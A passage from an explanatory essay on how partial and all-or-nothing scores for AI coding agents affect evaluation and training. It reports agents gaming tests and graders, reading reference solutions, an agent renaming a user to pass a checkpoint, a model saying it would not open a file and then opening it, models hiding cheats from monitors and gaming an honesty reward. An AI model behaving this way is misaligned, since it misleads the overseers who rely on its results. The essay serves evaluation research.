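A false pass on one of the ten booking tests always adds 0.1 to the pass rate, but it adds nothing to the binary score unless the other nine pass too. Suppose an agent does no real work but has an independent 30% chance of getting each test to pass falsely. Its average pass rate is 0.3, while its chance of passing all ten is about 6 in a million. Training on the pass rate would reinforce each false pass and could lead the model step by step to faking all ten, whereas the binary score would not reward the intermediate steps.

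This protection disappears when one attack defeats every test at once, as in the Berkeley demonstration. The agent then gets full marks under both scoring methods. An agent that can read the reference solution also doesn't need to defeat the tests one by one.

A binary score can increase the incentive to cheat near the end of the work. If an agent has honestly passed nine of ten tests and can't pass the last, cheating on it raises the agent's score by 0.1 under the pass rate and by 1 under the binary score.

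Partial credit also gives honest but incomplete work some reward, so training can reinforce behaviour other than cheating, but the effect may be small. In a group with one complete cheat, eight honest attempts that pass half the tests and seven that pass 30%, the cheat's advantage falls from 3.9 under pass-or-fail scoring to about 3.2, and the better honest attempts get about +0.3. Baronio and colleagues tried rewarding kernels that merely compiled or ran, and the model learned to produce kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. Like the brute-force programs that passed most of their tests, those kernels earned credit without bringing the work much closer to completion.

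Overall, the binary score is safer against attacks on single tests, and neither score is safe against an attack on the grader itself.

### Better tests and a grader out of reach

Hiding the tests prevents an agent from fitting its program to known inputs. METR hid them in its comparison, and the reviewers found no attempt that was fitted to the test inputs. But several agents found the human-written fix online, and METR had to exclude those runs. Hidden tests also miss faults in behavior they don't cover.

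Stronger tests narrow the gap. When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. But a stricter test may also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. In the earlier example, suppose a stricter suite cuts false passes from 3% to 1% but also rejects a quarter of the honest successes. The share of passes that are real rises from 40% to about 60%, while the measured success rate of honest work falls from 2% to 1.5%.

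An evaluator can keep the check out of reach by running the tests on a separate machine after the agent has finished and removing the answers from everything the agent can open. The checklist recommends isolating agents completely from the correct results. Cutting off the internet also helps, but it makes the task less realistic if a developer doing the same job would search for documentation. Isolation can also fail. In the OpenAI incident, a service that supplied software packages to all the agents led them to discover one another.

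An evaluator can also attack the benchmark before anyone relies on it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, compiled eight recurring flaws from past incidents and built BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to search benchmarks for those flaws. This takes less human work than a manual audit, but a benchmark that passes may still contain kinds of flaws that nobody has catalogued.

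### Reading the passes

Reviewing every attempt would take too long, but an evaluator looking for false passes needs to read only the attempts that passed, which in the example are 49 of 1,000. If the evaluator rejects nine-tenths of the false passes and none of the real ones, 20 real passes and about 3 false ones remain. The share of passes that are real rises from 40% to 87%.

Used this way, the log can only turn a pass into a failure. A persuasive log might keep a false pass from being overturned, but it can't get a failed repair scored as a success, as it could with the AI judges that relied on an agent's tone.

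AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes. It knows of no cheating that has inflated those results, though reviewers can only report cheating they recognise. The review delays results, and AISI warns that evaluators may not have time for it as developers release models faster.

Automatic review is cheaper. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy. A language model that judged the attempts was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating, and hidden tests improved detection very little. Hidden tests can still stop a program fitted to the visible tests from passing, but they are a poor detector of cheating, partly because a program written without cheating also fails them if it has a bug.

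Asking the agent whether it cheated is not enough. In AISI's experiments, models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs and opened the file in its next action, so a monitor that relied on its stated intention would have missed the cheat.

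### Penalties

Detection can also change what training rewards. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, a cheat always passes the tests, and a reviewer catches it with probability d. If a caught cheat earns 0, cheating earns 1 − d on average. When honest work succeeds 2% of the time, cheating earns more unless d is above 98%. If a caught cheat instead loses L points, cheating earns (1 − d) − dL on average. With d at 80%, honest work earns more if L is above 0.225.

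This calculation assumes that d stays the same during training. But a model earns the full reward for any cheat the detector misses, so training can shift it towards those cheats, as happened with the repetition detector in the PURE experiments. Phan and colleagues mention a related problem at Anthropic, which rolled back a training run after agents learned, among other things, to game an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers.

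Instructions are easier to add than penalties but less dependable. Phan and colleagues added a short reminder to the task, either to submit only one's own work or not to cheat. The reminders could reduce cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work.

Warnings against cheating may even do harm if training still rewards it. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained models in programming environments where they learned to cheat. Models trained with strict warnings against cheating later showed far more deception and sabotage than models whose instructions allowed it. Anthropic's explanation is that a model that learns to cheat against instructions also learns to break other rules. Because the reward in this experiment contradicted the warnings, the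 results don't show that a penalty that removes the gain from cheating would have the same effect.

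## Schemes that combine the two

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show partial progress, and a pass rate lets passing easy tests make up for failing hard ones. Several benchmarks and training methods therefore use both. The schemes below all count units set by the evaluator, so an agent can't raise its score by splitting its log into more steps. They differ in how much credit they give an unfinished attempt.

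For the booking repair, let o be the fraction of the eight ordinary tests that an attempt passes, c the fraction of the two clock-change tests, and r the fraction of all ten. Let S be 1 if all ten pass and 0 otherwise.

| Scheme | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate alone | r | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| All or nothing | S | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Completion bonus | 0.5r + 0.5S | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
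| Gate, then graded credit | o if c = 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Two groups of tests | 0.5 if o = 1, plus 0.5 if c = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Binary figure with checkpoints beside it | S, with r reported separately | 0 (0.8) | 0 (0.4) | 1 (1) |

The training method VeRPO weights each test by how many attempts in a group pass it, so an attempt's score depends on how the others did.

### A bonus for finishing

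The half-and-half formula in the table comes from *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 175 tasks in a simulated software company. Each task has checkpoints. The developers assigned points to each checkpoint according to its importance, and someone who had not written the task reviewed the points. An attempt's score is half the fraction of points it earns, plus 0.5 if it passes every checkpoint.

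The bonus makes finishing much more valuable than any earlier step. Passing the ninth booking test adds 0.05, and passing the tenth adds 0.55. But A still scores twice as high as B, because neither gets the bonus and the formula halves both pass rates.

In GRPO training, if every attempt in a group fails, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of one half, and the advantages are the same as with the plain pass rate. A completion bonus therefore can't correct misleading partial credit on tasks that the model never completes. An agent that stops early also keeps its partial credit, which it would lose under potential-based shaping.

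In an evaluation, the size of the bonus can decide the ranking. Agent P, with a success rate of 5% and a mean partial score of 0.48, gets 0.265 under the half-and-half formula. Agent Q, with 10% and 0.40, gets 0.25. Q ranks higher only if the bonus makes up more than about 62% of the score.

The best model in the 2024 benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%. The score is the average of the completion rate and the share of points earned, so the model must have earned about 48% of the points on average. The models that Xu and colleagues tested through companies' APIs ranked in the same order by completion rate and by score, so a completion bonus of any size would have produced the same ranking.

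Some of the checkpoints are based on the steps the agent took, such as its browsing history or its messages to simulated colleagues. One agent couldn't find the person it was supposed to ask, so it changed another user's name to that person's. It would have passed a checkpoint that required only a message to someone with that name.

### Gates

A gate is a condition that an attempt must meet before it can earn any credit. If the gate requires both clock-change tests to pass, A gets 0 no matter how many ordinary tests it passes. B gets 0.25 for the two ordinary tests it still passes, which puts it above A.

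That order depends on which tests serve as the gate. If the evaluator requires the eight ordinary tests to pass and grades the clock-change tests, A scores 0 because it repaired nothing, and B scores 0 because it broke working software.

Current coding benchmarks often use gates of this second kind. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, gave seven models 100 programming tasks written by engineers who knew the projects. Fourteen of the tasks have gates, for example that the project's own tests still pass or that the agent hasn't edited them. Some criteria are "blockers", which limit the score instead of setting it to 0. If criterion i has weight w_i and score s_i, and the weights sum to 1, an attempt scores

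- 0 if any gate fails
- the smaller of Σ w_i s_i and a cap κ if a blocker fails
- Σ w_i s_i otherwise

A cap can be too high to change the ranking. Suppose the ten booking tests have equal weight, the clock-change tests are blockers and κ is 0.6, the paper's example value. A then scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4. B ranks higher only if κ is below 0.4.

The benchmark solves the problem with A differently. Before releasing a task, the developers check that the untouched project scores 0 and fails every weighted criterion. An agent therefore can't earn credit for what already worked, which accounted for all of A's 0.8. Tests of existing behaviour can still serve as a gate to protect against damage.

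Partial credit separated some models whose rates of full success were close. The four lowest-ranked models earned full credit in only 1.0 to 3.8% of runs. With partial credit, their average scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, which was enough to show that Gemini 3.8 Flash was ahead of the other three.

Gates set 80 of the 3,495 runs to 0, and blockers capped another 274. Vrdoljak and colleagues write that the ranking would be the same without these rules, but by their own figures it would change near the bottom. The top four would keep their places. Grok 4.6 would gain 2.9 points and rise from seventh to fifth, with 35.1% against 34.7% for Qwen 3.8 Max and 33.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This change means little because the three are too close to separate statistically under the existing rules.

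Gates are also common outside programming. In *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional work on computers, a program for a cutting machine must avoid collisions before it earns any credit for the accuracy of the cut. A gate like this is easy to defend, because an accurate cut is no use if the machine crashes.

Other gates are harder to defend. In *PPT-Eval*, a benchmark of 120 PowerPoint tasks, Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) object to the gate-then-average rule of an earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2. That rule gives an attempt 0 if it fails any critical requirement, and otherwise averages its scores on the non-critical ones. In their example, an agent had to add a processor to a diagram. It drew the new circle but put it in the wrong place and didn't update a related chart. The rule gives this attempt 0, although the agent did part of the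 job. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, also uses a gate-then-average rule.

Their alternative is

score = max(0, mean of critical scores − 0.3 × (1 − mean of non-critical scores))

If the clock-change tests are critical, an attempt that passes one of them and all the ordinary tests would score 0 under the gate but 0.5 under this formula. B would score 0.775, because failures on non-critical requirements can lower the score by at most 0.3. That seems too high for a program that fails six of its eight ordinary tests. The formula is less strict than the gate, but the evaluator still has to decide which requirements are critical and now also has to choose the size of the penalty.

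To test their scoring, Gandhi and colleagues had people attempt 30 of the tasks, each time aiming for a planned level of completion. The scores put all the attempts with no progress and 89% of the perfect ones in the intended category, but only 44% of those with some progress and 62% of those with significant progress. The overall rank correlation was still fairly high, at 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. These results support the scoring as a whole but don't compare the formula with a gate. They also suggest that automatic graders recognise success and failure more reliably than partial progress.

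### Groups of tests

Programming contests can give partial credit without rewarding each test separately. In the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils, each task consists of subtasks with fixed point values. Under the 2026 rules, a program's score on a subtask is normally its lowest score on any test in that subtask. If tests can only be passed or failed, a program scores zero on the subtask unless it passes every test. PURE also takes a minimum, but over steps whose boundaries the model sets itself.

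The ICPC, a contest for university teams, treats all of a problem's tests as one group. NTU ICPC's *Environment*, a page for a similar university contest, explains that a program gets the verdict "Accepted" only if it passes all the tests, and "Wrong Answer" if its output is wrong on any of them. Attempts A and B would both get "Wrong Answer", whereas each would get half the marks if the tests were grouped as in the IOI.

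Grouping prevents a large number of easy tests from dominating the score. With 98 ordinary tests instead of eight, A's pass rate is 0.98, but its group score is still 0.5. Grouping also helps when one mistake makes several tests fail. B's single mistake broke six tests and lowered its pass rate by 0.6, but B fails only one group.

The evaluator still has to set the value of each group. If the clock-change group is worth v and the ordinary group 1 − v, B ranks above A only when v is more than 0.5. Large groups are also more vulnerable to bad tests. If each test has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting attempt C, C completes a group of eight tests 92% of the time but a group of 98 only 37% of the time.

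The IOI lets contestants submit up to 50 programs per task and adds up their best results on each subtask, a rule that would be a mistake in most agent evaluations. In the rules' example, a contestant's first program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks and the second earns 0 and 40. The contestant gets 30 + 40 = 70, although neither program scored more than 40. Under this rule, an agent that submitted A and then B would get full marks for the booking repair without writing a program that worked. This may be fair in a contest that rewards ideas, but the client needs a single working program, so the evaluator should score only the final one.

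The IOI also has a way to identify programs fitted to the hidden test data. It forbids contestants from reconstructing that data from the grader's feedback and exploiting it. This counts as cheating only if the program would solve significantly fewer tests after the organisers replaced them with equivalent ones, such as tests generated from a different random seed. An evaluator can check an agent's program in the same way.

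### Checkpoints beside a binary figure

An evaluator can also report the two scores separately. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and emails. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The paper reports the percentage of tasks completed in full as its main figure, alongside a partial score based on an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. The checkpoints apply to the final state and have no fixed order, so an agent can take a route the designers didn't expect.

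The best configuration, with Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. It therefore earned about 43% of the available credit on the tasks it didn't complete. None of the models in the developers' analysis of task length completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes. Partial scores on the long tasks stayed high, however, and the binary score alone would not reflect that progress.

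Four configurations had almost the same partial score but quite different completion rates:

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action at a time | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions at a time | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action at a time | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5, several actions at a time | 13.0% | 49.5% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest partial score and the lowest completion rate. The developers conclude that Claude Opus is better at turning progress into finished tasks. This is plausible but not certain, since the gap between the top and bottom rows is about six tasks. With 108 tasks, a completion rate near 15% has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points.

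Reporting the two scores separately means that nobody has to choose a bonus or a gate, and progress on easy checkpoints can't raise the main score. But anyone who wants a single ranking still has to choose between the two scores, and a developer can advertise whichever is more flattering.

The partial score needs much more checking than a single pass-or-fail result. OSWorld 2.0 has about 2,900 checkpoints. The developers looked for ways to earn credit without doing the work, and for correct work that the checks would reject. One task calls for the shortest walking route, but its checker tests only the points along the way, so a driving route would earn credit. People who had solved the tasks also checked that the weights were balanced.

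*iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 133 phone tasks with 1,123 criteria in total, shows how much a partial score can depend on the judge. With the developers' chosen judge, the share of tasks that met every criterion stayed within about 2.3 percentage points of a separate overall pass rate. A more lenient alternative judge gave an average score of 0.83 where human reviewers gave 0.70, and wrongly accepted 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the chosen judge.

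### How often the two scores disagree

All five of these benchmarks report both full success and partial credit:

| Benchmark | Best full-success rate | Partial score of the same agent | Example of a reversed order (full success / partial score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | 30.3% | 48%, without the bonus | None among the models reached through APIs |
| PPT-Eval | 62% | 81% | None over all 120 tasks |
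| OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Claude Opus 4.7 (18.2% / 48.9%) and GPT-5.5 (13.0% / 49.5%) |
| Agents' Last Exam, easiest tier | 38.1% | 64.7% | Codex (38.1% / 64.7%) and ALE-Claw (32.8% / 67.4%), both with GPT-5.5 |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 26.6% | 67.3% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (3.0% / 32.5%) and Qwen 3.8 Max (1.0% / 33.5%) |

The two scores mostly rank agents in the same order when the differences are large. Each reversal in the table is between agents that are close on at least one score, and none is firm evidence that the agents' true order differs between the two. Codex leads ALE-Claw in full success by between three and four of the 67 tasks in that tier. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned full credit in 15 of its 500 runs and Qwen 3.8 Max in 5, but their partial scores are statistically tied.

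The extra detail from partial scores is most useful where full success is rare. In the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, Codex completed none of the 38 tasks with either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4. Its partial score was 11.2% with GPT-5.5 and 0.0% with GPT-5.4.

Ranking models by full success can also produce two different orders, depending on how the evaluator counts repeated runs. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

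### Reweighting the tests during training

In training, the two scores have to produce one update. DELTA used the pass rate as the reward during a warm-up, then switched to pass-or-fail. VeRPO, the method in *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), changes how much each test counts and uses both rewards throughout.

A test counts as easy if ρ, the fraction of the model's attempts that pass it, is above 0.8. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a collection of programming problems, more than 90% of the tests were already easy for Qwen3-8B before training. The figures for two other collections were 57% and 58%. Many tests of medium difficulty also became easy during training.

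If test j has weight w_j, an attempt's reward is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes, and the group's average reward is Σ w_j ρ_j, where ρ_j is the fraction of the group's attempts that pass test j. If the weights are equal and there are many easy tests, those tests make up most of that average. The simplest way for an attempt to beat the average is then to pass a few more easy tests than usual, while progress on a hard test adds little. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this "cardinality bias".

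Giving rarely passed tests more weight may not be enough to keep easy tests from dominating the score. Suppose a problem has 100 easy tests with a pass rate ρ of 0.95 and ten hard ones with ρ = 0.2. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, and another passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones. With the weight exp(−2ρ), an easy test counts for 0.150 and a hard one for 0.670. The first program earns 90 × 0.150 = 13.5 and the second earns 50 × 0.150 + 5 × 0.670 = 10.85. The first program still scores higher because there are so many more easy tests.

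VeRPO also divides each weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty:

w_j = exp(−2ρ_j) / (N_j + δ), where N_j = Σ_k exp(−(ρ_j − ρ_k)² / 2σ²)

In the sum N_j, a test with the same ρ as test j adds 1, and a test with a very different ρ adds almost 0. The constant σ sets how close two tests must be to count as similar, and δ is a tiny number that keeps the division stable. In the example, each easy test is now worth 0.0015 and each hard one 0.067, so the first program earns about 0.14 and the second 0.41. The method effectively groups tests by difficulty automatically, though an attempt can still earn part of a group's value.

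VeRPO then adds a binary reward for passing every test. The model may revise its program after seeing test results, and VeRPO multiplies the binary reward by 0.95 for each turn used. It subtracts the group average from each of the two rewards and adds the results, without dividing by the standard deviation.

The booking repair's score depends on how the other attempts in its group did. Suppose eight attempts in a group of ten resemble A, one is B and one is C. Only two attempts pass the clock-change tests, so those tests get high weights. With the settings from the paper's worked examples and one turn per attempt, A earns 0.17, B 0.71 and C 1.79, including C's binary reward. In a group of only A, B and C, two attempts pass the clock-change tests and two pass the six ordinary tests that B broke, so VeRPO treats all eight tests as equally hard. A then earns 0.33 and B earns 0.20.

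The method therefore rewards rare successes, which may not be the most important ones. A faulty test that rejects most correct programs would also look hard, and a program that happened to pass it would earn a large reward.

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 problems, with ten attempts per problem and up to four turns per attempt. The table gives the percentage of new problems solved on three of their benchmarks:

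| Training reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary only | 31.6 | 30.5 | 43.3 |
| Pass rate only | 29.4 | 29.6 | 43.5 |
| Difficulty weights only | 35.2 | 30.3 | 41.6 |
| VeRPO's weights, without the binary reward | 37.6 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| Pass rate plus binary | 35.8 | 32.0 | 44.3 |
| Difficulty weights plus binary | 35.1 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| VeRPO | 40.4 | 33.1 | 45.7 |

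VeRPO did best on all five benchmarks in the comparison. The plain pass rate did worse than the binary reward on Codeforces and LiveCodeBench, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that the pass rate gave no lasting advantage. Difficulty weights alone had mixed results. They did 3.6 percentage points better than the binary reward on Codeforces, although the paper's text describes them as worse.

Partial credit accounts for 5.8 points of VeRPO's 8.8-percentage-point lead over the ordinary binary reward on Codeforces. When Wang, Liu and colleagues removed the partial credit but kept the method's other changes, the model solved 34.7% of the problems, still about 3 percentage points more than with the binary reward.

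The average improvement over the binary reward across all benchmarks was also smaller, at 3.1 percentage points when the model could revise its programs and 1.3 when it had a single turn. The results don't include a range across repeated training runs, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved by 3.5 points on average, so the benefit is less likely to be specific to one model.

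Part of the benefit probably comes from having fewer groups that produce no update. Such groups typically made up 60 to 70% of the total under the binary reward, but less than 25% for most of training under VeRPO. The pass rate also reduces their number, but it didn't improve the results when used alone, so the weights matter as well as the number of updates.

### The same four questions for each scheme

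| Scheme | Can the agent change the number of units? | Can easy units outweigh the hard one? | Does a failed attempt carry information? | How many checks need protection? | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion bonus | No | Yes, among failed attempts | Yes | Every check, because each one pays separately | A still ranks above B |
| Gate, then graded credit | No | No, if the hard unit is the gate | Only if it passes the gate | The gate first, then every graded check | People disagree about what should be a gate |
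| Groups of tests | No | Not by their number, but the easy group can be worth more | Only if it completes a group | Every group | Someone must choose the groups and their values |
| Binary figure with checkpoints beside it | No | Not in the binary figure, but they can in the partial score | Yes, in the partial score | The full set for the binary figure, and each checkpoint for the partial score | The two figures can favour different agents |
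| VeRPO | No, but the attempts affect the weights | Less easily, if few attempts pass the hard unit | Usually | Every test, especially those that few attempts pass | Rare successes may not be the important ones |

The schemes also differ in how much an agent gains by faking individual tests. The agent that does no real work but has a 30% chance of faking each test averages 0.3 under the pass rate, 0.15 under the completion bonus, 0.045 under the two groups and 0.027 under the gate. Gates and groups keep much of the all-or-nothing rule's protection because the agent must fake several tests before it earns anything.
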